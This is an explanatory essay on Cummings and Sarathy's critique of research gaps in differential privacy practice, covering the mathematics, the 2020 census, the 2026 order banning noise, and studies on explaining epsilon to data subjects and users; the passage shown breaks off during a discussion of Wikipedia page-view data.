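# Cummings and Sarathy on the Research Gaps around Usable Differential Privacy

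## What is differential privacy, and what do Cummings and Sarathy say is missing?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what they reveal about any one person. An organisation usually meets it by adding random noise to its results, whose scale it can calculate in advance. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006, and Apple, Google, the US Census Bureau and the Wikimedia Foundation have since used it. In *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), the computer scientists Rachel Cummings and Jayshree Sarathy argue that the theory of DP has advanced faster than its practice, and that researchers should now focus on the people who deploy DP, those who rely on it and those who appear in the data.

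Removing names from a dataset does not protect people well. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched the gender, zip code and birth date in public voter rolls against "de-identified" medical records and found the governor of Massachusetts among the patients. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, describe this case and report that those three facts uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, imagines an employer that pays for health insurance and sees a running count of staff in cancer treatment. If the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer learns something about that employee without seeing any medical records.

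### The definition

Call any procedure that takes in a dataset and returns a partly random result a mechanism, M. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ in a single record. In Cummings and Sarathy's version, one record changes and the size stays fixed; another common version adds or removes a record. The left side is the chance that the published result falls in S when the mechanism runs on D. The right side is the same chance for D′, multiplied by e^ε. The limit also holds with D and D′ swapped. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so the result cannot depend on anybody's data, which makes it private but useless. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5.

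The last term, δ, allows for rare results that break the e^ε limit. Steinke suggests setting it to one in a million or less. In *The privacy loss random variable*, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted shows that δ depends on both how likely these results are and how far they exceed the limit, so it is slightly inaccurate to describe δ as the probability that something goes wrong, as people often do.

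Two organisations can quote the same ε and protect very different things, because a record need not be a person. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a page from an open-source project, uses the example of a dataset of taxi trips. If the unit of privacy (what the guarantee protects) is the person, nobody can learn whether a given passenger took any taxi. If the unit is the trip, each trip stays hidden, but the passenger's rough number of trips may not. Where one passenger can take up to ten trips, the weaker, trip-level guarantee needs only a tenth of the noise at the same ε.

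### A count with noise

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have hepatitis C, and the true number is 40. Changing one patient's record moves the count by at most 1. The clinic draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, and adds it to 40.

The chance of publishing a value near y is then proportional to e^(−ε|y−40|). If one infected patient's record had read "negative", the true count would have been 39 and the chance proportional to e^(−ε|y−39|). The distances from y to 39 and to 40 differ by at most 1, so the two chances differ by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires when δ = 0.

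Suppose an adversary knows every record except one patient's and starts out 50% sure that this patient is infected. By Bayes' rule, the adversary's odds after seeing the result are at most e^ε times the odds before, so their certainty can rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% of results fall within | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
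|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 14 | ±30 | 52.5% |
| 1 | about 1.4 | ±3 | 73% |
| 5 | about 0.3 | ±0.6 | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1 the clinic might publish 25 or 60, which is close to worthless for a count of 40. The noise would barely affect a count of 40,000, because it does not grow with the count. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2025) warn that the noise distorts small groups' counts most, in a policy brief that uses the disputed 2020 US census as its case study. At ε = 5, rounding the noisy answer to the nearest whole number would give the true count about 92% of the time, but most of the protection would be gone. Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that an adversary can go from 10% suspicion to 94%.

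If the patient is infected, an adversary this well informed reaches the ceiling whenever the noise is positive, which is half the time. Adversaries who know less about the other patients face the same ceiling but usually stay well below it.

The guarantee is also relative, because DP limits only the added risk from taking part in a study. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), uses the example of Gertrude, a fictional 65-year-old coffee drinker with a $100,000 life insurance policy. A medical study finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes, so her insurer raises its estimate of her chance of dying within the year from 1% to 2%, and her premium from $1,000 to $2,000. DP doesn't prevent this increase, which would happen whether or not she took part. But if the researchers publish with ε = 0.01, taking part can raise the insurer's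 estimate to at most 2.02%, which would add $20 to her premium, even if her own tests put her risk at 50%.

### The budget

Most organisations publish more than one number from a dataset. When a mechanism adds fresh noise to each release, the probabilities multiply, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ combine into e^(ε₁+ε₂) and the epsilons add up. In an example from Near and Darais, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each give a total of 1. An organisation can therefore set a privacy-loss budget, the total epsilon allowed for all releases from a dataset, and deduct each release's epsilon from it.

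Repeated releases use up the privacy budget quickly. If the clinic published its count every week for a year at ε = 0.1, the total would be 5.2, and the limit on how certain an adversary could be would rise above 99%, even though each count had noise of about 14. If the clinic instead split a total budget of 1 equally among ten different counts, each would need noise of about 14, compared with about 1.4 for a single count that used the whole budget. Somebody has to decide which counts should be more accurate, which Steinke, writing for technical readers, calls a value judgement.

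Adding up the ε of every release gives a pessimistic total. Steinke proves that no better general rule exists when δ = 0, but also points out how unlikely the worst case is. The privacy loss from the clinic's 52 weekly counts would reach that total only if all 52 draws of noise were positive, which would happen about once in 4.5 quadrillion years of publishing. A small δ lets an organisation disregard such unlikely events and prove a lower total ε for the same releases.

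### Who adds the noise

In the clinic example, someone trustworthy holds the raw records, but DP does not require this. Canonne (2020), in *Trust Models, and Notions of Privacy*, reduces the options to the question of whom a person trusts with sensitive data.

In the central model, a data curator holds the data and decides how to share them. The curator, who may be a person or an organization, collects true records and adds noise once, to the result. This gives the best accuracy that DP allows. But in NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, Near and Darais stress that DP protects only the output, so a thief who breaks into the curator's server gets all the true records.

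In the local model, people don't have to trust anyone with their raw data, because each person adds noise before sending anything. Ted's example is a survey on illegal drugs in which each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the respondent tells the truth. If it lands tails, a second coin flip determines the answer. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε is about 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated rate of drug use is 30%.

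The drawback is noise in every answer. According to *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018), a count over n people has an error of about 1/ε in the central model and at least about √n/ε in the local one. For a million people at ε = 1, ignoring constant factors, the error is around 1 in the central model and around 1,000 in the local one. Apple uses the local model to learn which emojis people like, but according to NIST the results are useful only for the most popular ones. Even so, the central and local models are the two most widely used, according to *Models Matter* (2024), which Cummings co-wrote.

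The shuffle model falls between the central and local models. People send lightly noised data to an intermediary, which mixes the messages so that the curator cannot tell who sent what. Cheu and colleagues prove that a count can then be nearly as accurate as in the central model. Each person needs to add very little noise because their message is hidden among everyone else's. For a million people, ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the formula requires only about a dozen people to answer at random, again ignoring constant factors.

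Cummings and Sarathy describe the shuffle model a little too favourably. They say that its data is "randomly permuted (but not noised)" and that its accuracy matches the central model's. In the protocol that Cheu and colleagues analyse, however, people do add noise, and the accuracy matches for counts and sums. Cheu and colleagues prove that picking the most common of many attributes takes exponentially more data in a shuffle protocol with one message per person than in the central model. An organisation that chose shuffling based on the summary could get less accurate results than it expected.

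### The paper

Cummings and Sarathy were both at Columbia University when they wrote the paper. Cummings was in industrial engineering and operations research and in the Data Science Institute, and Sarathy was in the institute. They presented the paper in Atlanta in November 2023, at an IEEE conference on trust, privacy and security in intelligent systems, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024.

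Cummings and Sarathy accept both that DP is the "gold standard" of private data analysis and that it is very hard to use. They observe that computer scientists largely agree on the definition and its assumptions, but that demographers, lawyers and executives understand privacy differently and reopen every question. They say nearly all deployments have brought confusion and dispute, and they take this as a sign that researchers have been working on the wrong problems, or at least on too few. Most of the literature concerns theory, and the study of how people use DP had only recently begun when they wrote.

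The clinic example illustrates the gaps Cummings and Sarathy describe. The clinic can calculate exactly how much noise each ε requires, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether 73% certainty about a patient is acceptable, what to tell the patients, or who should decide. How to choose ε is the best-known of these open questions, and Cummings and Sarathy insist that it is one of many.

Cummings and Sarathy propose putting policy and practice at the centre of research. By "policy" they mainly mean an organisation's own rules, such as when a company should use DP and with what settings, though they expect progress there to inform public policy. "Practice" covers the design, deployment and use of DP systems. They are also open to alternatives that keep some of DP's insights but relax its guarantee.

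They sort the missing work into five categories and give a short verdict on each.

| Category | What is hard | Cummings and Sarathy's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations of use | Judging risks, context and incentives; combining DP with other protections | Research agendas must shift towards context and stakeholders' needs |
| Communication | Explaining DP to different groups, including settings other than ε | Promising first research; needs more depth |
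| Design and policy | Choosing the definition, the unit of privacy and ε; planning the whole data pipeline | Theory still needs translating into practical guidance |
| Practice | Cleaning and exploring data; setting limits on data values; tools | Promising tools; need more attention and investment |
| Trust and governance | Oversight, documentation, audits | Very early; needs joint effort and commitments |

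The verdicts are rough because they aren't based on a scale, so "promising" may not mean the same amount of remaining work for communication as for practice. The categories also overlap, and Cummings and Sarathy say the last one largely collects suggestions from the other four. They offer the list as a starting point and do not claim it is complete.

Cummings and Sarathy present no new data. They draw on a literature review and more than 15 years of combined professional experience. They report no search terms or rules for which studies to include, whereas *SoK*, a 2025 review of usability studies, took a systematic approach. They write as computer scientists who regularly deal with lawyers, executives and data subjects (the people the data describe), but they claim no expertise in those fields. They acknowledge that their findings lean towards advancing DP and add that DP is not always the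 best approach.

This approach works well for showing that a problem exists, since a few well-documented cases are enough. Cummings and Sarathy cite plenty, including studies of curators who struggled to set ε. But the approach is poorly suited to finding out how common a problem is, or which of the five categories holds organisations back the most. It also can't show that the recommendations work, because Cummings and Sarathy did not test them.

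The evidence probably also has some selection bias, because researchers who build DP systems mostly meet organisations that already want one. An agency that briefly considered DP and went back to rounding its figures would leave little trace in the literature or in Cummings and Sarathy's experience, yet its reasons might be the most useful to know. Several of the studies central to the argument are also their own earlier work, so the literature and their experience are not independent evidence.

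## When should an organisation use differential privacy, and who should decide?

An organisation has to decide whether to use DP before it picks an ε. Cummings and Sarathy argue that people misunderstand each other at this stage because they mean different things by "privacy risk". The risk that DP limits may not be the one that worries patients, lawyers or executives.

### Disagreements about risk

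In the United States, anyone can use aggregated census data to guess a person's race from their surname with fair accuracy. DP advocates say that this doesn't violate the person's privacy, because the guess would be just as good if that person had never filled in a census form. They are measuring relative risk, but someone whose race a stranger has inferred may care only about the absolute risk, meaning the chance that the stranger is right. Cummings and Sarathy leave the dispute open and concede that this kind of inference is hard to prevent. The advocates are right that no individual could avoid the guess by staying out of the data, but that doesn't settle whether the census agency should publish the data.

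DP also protects individuals or small groups, but does not hide facts about larger groups. If a hospital publishes its death rate with DP, the noise hides each patient's record but barely changes the rate. An extension called attribute privacy aims to hide facts like this rate too. Some DP experts hold that inferences about a population are never privacy violations. Others accept that these inferences can do real harm, and defend DP as a way to deal with the risk to individuals separately. The second view seems stronger. DP cannot protect Gertrude, a coffee drinker, from having her premium doubled after a medical study. That would take a rule about what insurers may do with research findings.

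DP assumes a worst-case attacker who knows every record except one, and protecting against that attacker makes the figures less accurate. People involved in deployments have objected that such attackers don't match their experience. DP advocates reply that data and computing power keep growing, so an assumption about what attackers don't know may become false after the figures are published. Cummings and Sarathy accept this argument but think it rarely persuades people who don't already think about privacy this way. They also think the older methods of rounding and withholding figures protect against too narrow a range of attacks.

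### Describing a realistic attack

Cummings and Sarathy want risk frameworks that are rigorous and describe attacks people actually fear, and they worked on one themselves, *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024). *Attaxonomy* starts from the complaint that ε has no units or context, and divides an attack into three roles. A "crafter" determines whether the dataset is a worst case or a typical draw from a population, and whether the target is an event, a person or a group. An "attacker" has some access to the mechanism, some knowledge of the population and the dataset, and a goal, such as finding out whether someone is in the data or recovering their record. An "evaluator" decides what counts as success and what to compare it with.

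Most of the theory covers an attacker who knows all but one record. Balle and colleagues showed earlier that, under pure DP, a release can multiply such an attacker's chance of recovering the missing record by at most e^ε. An attacker with a 1% chance of guessing correctly could therefore reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the bound is 148%, so it doesn't limit the attacker.

Cummings and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows only what the population looks like, and prove limits on how well this attacker can reconstruct a record. They measure success by comparing the attacker's guess with either a randomly chosen record or the closest record in the dataset. They prove that protecting against this attacker is a strictly weaker requirement than protecting against the well-informed one. An organisation that can defend the assumption that attackers know only about the population might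 therefore justify adding less noise.

They tried the taxonomy on a dataset of births that Israel's Ministry of Health had released with DP in February 2024. It gave them a detailed way to describe the threats and reason about ε, but they did the exercise after the release, so it can't show whether officials would have chosen differently. *Reflections from the Differential Privacy Beyond Algorithms Workshop*, by Abdu, Jain and colleagues, summarises an August 2024 meeting that Cummings and Sarathy helped to organise. Participants liked the idea of a catalogue of attacks but warned that known attacks are weaker than the best possible ones, so anyone relying on the catalogue could underestimate the risk.

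### Norms and incentives

The context includes more than a realistic attacker. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Patients expect a doctor to send their test results to a specialist but not to their employer. The DP formula is the same whoever receives the result. Cummings and Sarathy, citing work by Benthall and Cummings, suggest using the theory to decide whether DP would help.

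Cummings and Sarathy give the example of a company that collects health data, shares aggregated statistics with insurers and is considering differential privacy. The company should first ask whether its users accept sharing statistics with outsiders, with insurers in particular, or in ways that can harm individual users. If users object to insurers having the statistics at all, the noise added by differential privacy doesn't address their objection.

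Sometimes an organisation should not use DP. Advertisers may be unable to work with noisy estimates of ad revenue, and some public statistics need a method that anyone can follow. Participants in the discussions that Abdu and colleagues record added that noise could swamp the figures for small and marginalised groups. They also mentioned that organisations that delete user identifiers early can't tell later which records belong to the same person. These warning signs are useful, but an organisation that recognises them still has no procedure for weighing them against the benefits of DP.

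Organisations also have their own reasons for using or avoiding DP. Cummings and Sarathy argue that managers are wrong to think privacy conflicts with accuracy, because people may not answer a census they don't trust. If non-citizens, victims of domestic violence and tenants who break occupancy rules don't respond, the data about these groups becomes less accurate. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. The effect also depends on whether people believe their data is protected, and an organisation may find it easier to create that belief than to provide the protection.

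This makes "privacy washing" attractive. Cummings and Sarathy describe a messaging app that uses local DP to learn which GIFs are popular. The app can tell users that it adds noise to their keystrokes and GIF choices before aggregating them. But the company alone decides what to collect, how to protect it and which ε to use, and ε does not measure how much say users have in those decisions. A company can also use DP to dismiss concerns about consent that don't translate into mathematics, or to justify collecting more data. Cummings and Sarathy ask researchers to find out when business incentives conflict with privacy. Yet they also advise presenting DP to executives as a competitive advantage and a way to avoid liability, and a company could pursue both with a very weak guarantee.

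### Asking the people affected

If a company can't be left to judge its own motives, one remedy is to give other people a say. Cummings and Sarathy want organisations to offer vulnerable people both power and oversight. They admit this can go wrong. Researchers have seen people's concerns get lost in the design process, or stall a deployment completely, because every worry about data collection gets labelled "privacy".

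A stall may be the right result if people object to the data collection itself, but if the organisation already uses the data without protection, a stall leaves everyone worse off. Participants in the 2024 workshop similarly thought that engagement mattered less where DP would improve an existing unprotected use, and much more where an organisation collects new data and offers DP as reassurance. For large populations, they suggested elected or appointed representatives.

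The US census belongs with the fresh collections, and it has given these ideas their hardest test.

### The 2020 census

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that would identify a particular person's answers. From 1990, the Bureau protected its census tables partly by swapping some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the details secret because an attacker could have used them to undo some of the protection. Data users got used to treating the counts as exact, and people redrawing electoral districts worked as if the counts were accurate down to the individual.

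The Census Bureau switched to differential privacy (DP) for the 2020 census, under its chief scientist John Abowd. Officials said they did so because faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to re-identify people, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR story from June 2026. The Bureau added noise to the detailed figures used for drawing voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. Early tests alarmed many data users. Alabama sued to block the method but later dropped the case, and states drew their maps with the noisy data.

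The Bureau could now publish its method, but Cummings and Sarathy think this openness backfired. Officials assured users that the DP noise was smaller than the error already in the data, but that reassured only people who knew about the earlier error. Publishing the privacy budget also made it obvious that more accuracy for one group meant less for another. When the Bureau discussed how much of the budget tribal communities should get, the openness made it harder to learn what people needed. Users also concentrated on ε, the most visible setting, and paid less attention to other important choices.

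This account, which relies heavily on a study by Sarathy and the researcher danah boyd, explains persuasively why the Bureau's reassurances failed. But with the switch, users learned about the noise and the noise itself also changed. Some of them had good reason to worry about the accuracy of small counts, whatever they had believed about earlier censuses, so nobody can tell from this one case how much of the anger came from learning about the noise.

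### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, bans "noise infusion" in everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, a step that Cummings and Sarathy had not discussed. The order, in force from 4 June 2026, makes accuracy and objectivity "a primary objective". The agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or giving ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

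The order doesn't explain what is wrong with noise. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that the "indiscriminate use" of noise had "undermined confidence in the department's products", but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. In an August post, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, Census Bureau officials cite concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The officials count swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers much more than DP.

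Bureau leaders gave a fuller defence at a statistics conference in Boston that month. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that they argued users can see the effects of coarsening and withholding more easily than those of noise. This is a fair point, because a reader who finds ages in ten-year bands knows that the exact ages are missing.

Coarse figures are not necessarily more accurate, though. Rounding a count to the nearest ten shifts it by 2.5 on average, while DP noise on a single count at ε = 1 shifts it by 1 on average. Rounding error never exceeds 5, but rounding can give a well-informed adversary certainty. If the adversary knows of 44 infected patients and wants to know about one more, a published 40 means that person is not infected, and a published 50 means they are. An agency with thousands of tables can give each only a small share of its ε, so rounding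 can be more accurate, but the order rules out the comparison in advance.

According to Hart, the Bureau may still approve probabilistic rounding for individual products outside the 2030 census. This method also adds random error. For example, it might round 43 to 40 seven times in ten and to 50 the other three times.

### The objections

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Dwork helped to invent DP and has an obvious stake in it, but one of the post's examples can be checked with arithmetic. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistical agency never publishes a figure for a single business. With invented numbers, its tables might look like this:

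| Published total | Businesses it covers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 28 |
| Brewing | Both breweries | 32 |
| Bottling | Both bottlers | 13 |
| Publicly owned | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 20 |

Adding the brewing and publicly owned totals and subtracting the South Bend total gives 24. That is twice the staff of the North Bend brewery, so the brewery employs 12 people, and the other three figures can be calculated from there. The agency could prevent this by withholding a total, but it would have to look for such combinations across all its tables.

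The post also attributes the order to politics. Its main evidence is an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, the president's budget director. In it, the group complains that DP would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship even if the census asked about it. The Bureau has been trying out a citizenship question in its 2026 test, according to Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The explainer shows what an influential group wanted, but it does not prove why the Department acted.

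The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) reports that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concern about losing local data under the ban. The association has its own interest in detailed data, but it represents the kind of user who had complained about noise.

The demographer Steven Ruggles, a prominent critic of DP in the census, doesn't clearly belong to either side. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) describes a March 2025 paper in which Ruggles argued that replacing the American Community Survey with fully synthetic data would harm quality more than DP had. The survey is the Bureau's main annual source of local social data. The order now also rules out this replacement, which Ruggles opposed even more strongly than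 DP. But he published his argument before the order existed, so it doesn't show what he thinks of the order.

### The first months under the ban

Bureau leaders said in August that they would not discontinue any products, although one of them, Michael Hawes, accepted that consequences were "unavoidable". Two days after the Boston session, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested to the Commerce Secretary on 4 September.

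The delay was short. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) notes that the one-year estimates, the survey's first release under the new policy, appeared on 29 October. That is good news for cities and states, but it barely tests the fears about rural areas, because the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people and a supplement covers those with at least 20,000, according to a notice from the Census Bureau (2026). Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing those in January 2027.

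Even then the evidence will be incomplete, because the Census Bureau is phasing the policy in and does not expect the survey to comply fully until 2029. Some employment statistics will continue to contain noise until the Bureau renegotiates agreements with states that require it.

### Who decided?

At the Boston meeting Hawes called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who heads the non-profit Data Foundation, said from the floor that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a choice about acceptable risk. Cummings and Sarathy would largely agree. But calling the choice of ε a value judgement doesn't determine who gets to make it, and in June 2026 the Department made that judgement.

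The Department also went beyond setting priorities. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance* treats the order as both a policy choice about risk and a directive on method. If officials had only wanted more accuracy, they could have told the Bureau to use a larger ε and accept the extra risk openly. Instead they banned noise, while Bureau leaders insist that the confidentiality standard hasn't changed. Under both constraints, the Bureau has to publish less detail. Damien Desfontaines's blog post *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* also argues that banning a tool doesn't remove the trade-offs.

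The Bureau had disclosed its method, released test data and heard objections, but its parent department could still overrule it in a two-page order. This is awkward for an agenda that concentrates on organisations' own policies. Better explanations might have won over some data users and left the Department with fewer complaints to cite. But they would have done little to win over opponents who disliked DP because it hides individuals' citizenship, which is something DP is meant to do.

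Cummings and Sarathy mostly treat policymakers as people who need better information. They say little about who has the legal authority to choose a method, or what should stop a later official from reversing the choice. The 2024 workshop came closer to addressing these questions. Its law and policy group agreed that regulations should set principles and leave technical details to experts. Another group warned that experts' criticism of a deployment could support arguments the experts don't endorse.

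A new administration could revoke the order before 2030. But the Bureau plans to publish trial data for the next census in mid-2027 and hold a dress rehearsal in 2028, so it will have to design and test much of the replacement while the ban is in force.

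## Do data subjects and data users understand what they are told?

Once an organisation has chosen DP, it has to explain that choice to people who need to know very different things. Cummings and Sarathy list eight audiences and argue that one explanation can't serve them all.

| Audience | What they have to decide |
|---|---|
| Data subjects | Whether to contribute their data |
| Engineers and their managers | How to build a reliable system and track the privacy loss over many releases |
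| Privacy officers | Whether DP suits the organisation better than older methods, and whether a release is safe |
| Data curators | How large the privacy-loss budget should be, and who gets how much of it |
| Data users | How far to trust a conclusion that rests on noisy figures |
| Executives | Whether to adopt DP, and how to defend the results |
| Lawyers | Whether the law requires DP, and whether DP satisfies the law |
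| Policymakers | What new rules on data and privacy should demand |

Most of the evidence is about data subjects, with a little about data users. Two of the studies the paper relies on for data subjects are experiments that Cummings co-wrote.

### What people expect from DP

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, surveyed 1,216 and then 1,208 US respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Half the respondents imagined that a friend had asked for their salary on behalf of a pay-transparency project. The other half imagined that their doctor had asked them to share their medical records with a research non-profit.

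In the first survey, people chose which possible leaks they would want to know about before deciding whether to share their data. About 60% chose the sharing of their data with another organisation, 55% chose access by the organisation itself or its representative, and 52% chose hackers. Fewer chose data analysts (44%), published graphs (41%) or police with a court order (40%). The researchers then told them that a leak they had chosen was impossible, about as likely as a breach of their bank account, or more likely than that, with the risk level assigned at random. Among people who cared about hackers, the odds of agreeing to share were three times as high when the risk was zero as when it was high. Among those who cared about police or other organisations, the odds were twice as high.

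For graphs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This result is awkward for the central model, because published results are the only item on the list that it typically protects. But the estimate for graphs was also an increase, to about 1.5 times the odds, so a larger survey might have found an effect.

For the second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of DP from companies, news outlets and academic work. They sorted these into six themes and used one short description for each. These included descriptions of DP as the gold standard, as a technique that Apple and Uber use, and as offering "almost no risk by joining the dataset". Each respondent read either one description or nothing about privacy, then said whether they would share their data and which leaks they thought were possible.

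Every description made people feel safer from at least one leak. The one that promised almost no risk had the widest effect. It more than doubled the odds that respondents believed hackers couldn't learn their data. That belief is correct in the local model, where the organisation never holds the true data, but wrong in a typical central deployment. None of the six descriptions named the model, nor did most real descriptions, so even a careful reader couldn't have known what to expect. Respondents were right about roughly half of the leaks if the system was central and fewer than half if it was local.

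No description of differential privacy made people clearly more willing to share their data. Cummings and colleagues suspect that the descriptions reassure people about one risk, such as hackers, when they are worried about another, such as partner organisations. This is plausible but untested, because different people answered the two surveys.

An earlier experiment by Aiping Xiong and colleagues found that DP did make people more willing to share sensitive data. Xiong's team used longer descriptions and excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension test. Both results could be right, because most people who encounter DP on a website, unlike Xiong's participants, will read only a sentence or two and take no test. Cummings and colleagues suggest listing which leaks DP prevents and which it doesn't. An organization using central DP could tell people that its charts won't expose them but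 that a hacker or a court order still might.

### Explaining ε

None of the six descriptions gave a value for ε. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to explain ε to 963 US respondents from Prolific, another survey site.

Respondents imagined that their company was asking staff whether they felt supported by their manager. They wanted to answer no, but the manager might retaliate. The manager knows that everyone else will say yes, starts out 50% sure that the respondent will say no, and sees only a noisy count of the "no" answers. The true count is therefore 0 or 1, and the manager's best guess is "no" whenever the reported count is above 0.5. Laplace noise puts the report on the wrong side of 0.5 with probability ½e^(−ε/2), which gives these figures:

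| ε | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if the employee stays out | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if the employee says no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some respondents read the two figures for a single ε as text. Others also saw them as icon arrays, which are grids of 100 small pictures with some filled in. A third group instead got sample reports showing five counts the manager might see if the respondent took part and five if the respondent didn't. Some of these counts were fractional or negative. One control group read about a survey with no privacy protection, and a second read a general description of DP, adapted from Xiong's work, that left out ε.

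Two true-or-false questions tested comprehension. They asked whether saying no made the manager more likely to believe "no", and whether it made the manager more than twice as likely to believe it. Compared with people who saw sample reports, those who saw odds in text had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and those who saw them in icon arrays had 7.6 times the odds. People who were better with numbers also scored higher.

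The test favoured the odds formats, though, because they give the figures that respondents were asked about. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so nobody could detect a difference of 1 from five sample counts on each side. People can evidently compare two frequencies when an organisation works them out. That is useful, but it falls well short of understanding DP. The wording also exaggerates the danger at low ε. Respondents read that 52 reports in 100 would lead the manager to "believe" they had said no, but at ε = 0.1 such a report leaves the manager at most 52.5% sure.

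No format made people feel that they understood the protection better than the general description did. The odds formats gave them a stronger sense that they had enough information to decide, but did not make them more confident in their decision.

All three formats made people more willing to share than the general description did. People also responded to the strength of the protection. Their willingness to share fell as ε rose, and in the fitted model, the odds of sharing at ε = 4 were a little under half those at ε = 0.1.

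The people who saw sample reports understood the risk worst, yet they were more willing to share their data than those who saw odds. A company that tested these explanations and chose the one that brought in the most data would have picked the one people understood least.

Both experiments asked about hypothetical decisions, and people on these survey sites are younger and better educated than Americans in general. Real employees who feared for their jobs might read more carefully, or might not believe the company's figures.

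### What other studies add

*SoK*, the 2025 review of usability studies, covers 27 papers, selected from 757 candidates found in a July 2024 search of four digital libraries. All of the studies drew their participants from the United States or Europe, and most of those on the general public used paid survey sites. The findings may not transfer to people elsewhere, who may have different ideas about what a government or company will do with their data.

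The reviewers conclude that no single format works for everyone, but pictures usually help more than text alone. In one study, drawings of a lottery explained the noise in the local model better than text or tables did. Pictures can also mislead, as when another team used metaphors such as blurred portraits and some interviewees came away believing their data would be completely anonymous. In a third study, a picture of how a system randomly flips people's answers increased trust, but some people who understood it still made riskier choices.

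The evidence for icon arrays is weaker than the review suggests. In the experiment by Nanayakkara and colleagues, participants felt they understood better with text or icon arrays than with sample reports, by similar amounts, and neither format clearly beat the general description on this measure. Cummings and Sarathy write, however, that icon arrays improved both felt and tested understanding compared with the other formats.

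The studies are also hard to compare because they measure understanding in different ways. Some infer it from willingness to share data, which the sample reports show is a poor measure. Nearly all of them explain either DP in general or ε. The unit of privacy gets very little attention, although it can matter as much as ε.

### Wikipedia's page views

Data users face a different problem because they work with figures that someone else has already made noisy. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues, including Cummings, studied this in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025). They used the unusual case of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and publishes daily page views by country in two protected versions.

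The older version, from 2021, rounds each count up to the next hundred and leaves out pages with 1,000 views or fewer in a country that day. The DP version, from 2023, counts at most ten page views per device per day, adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and drops results below 90. The noise stays within about 36 views 95% of the time.

Leaving out rarely read pages is not enough to protect readers. An attacker who wants to know which country someone lives in could use bots to bring an obscure page's view count exactly up to the cut-off in every country, then email that person a link to it. When the person opens the link, the page appears in the figures for their country.

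The researchers wrote a guide to each version and revised both after interviews with five privacy experts. The experts expected rounding to be easier to understand but to make people overconfident. Fifteen people with data-science experience then worked with both versions, in varying order, in sessions of about an hour. Nine had used Wikipedia traffic data, but only three knew much about what DP means or how people use it.

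In one of the three tasks, participants had to find the most-viewed page on a given day and give a 95% confidence interval for its true count, and 14 of the 15 succeeded. But the guides stated the margin of error for a single count, so this task mainly tested whether people could find and apply that figure.

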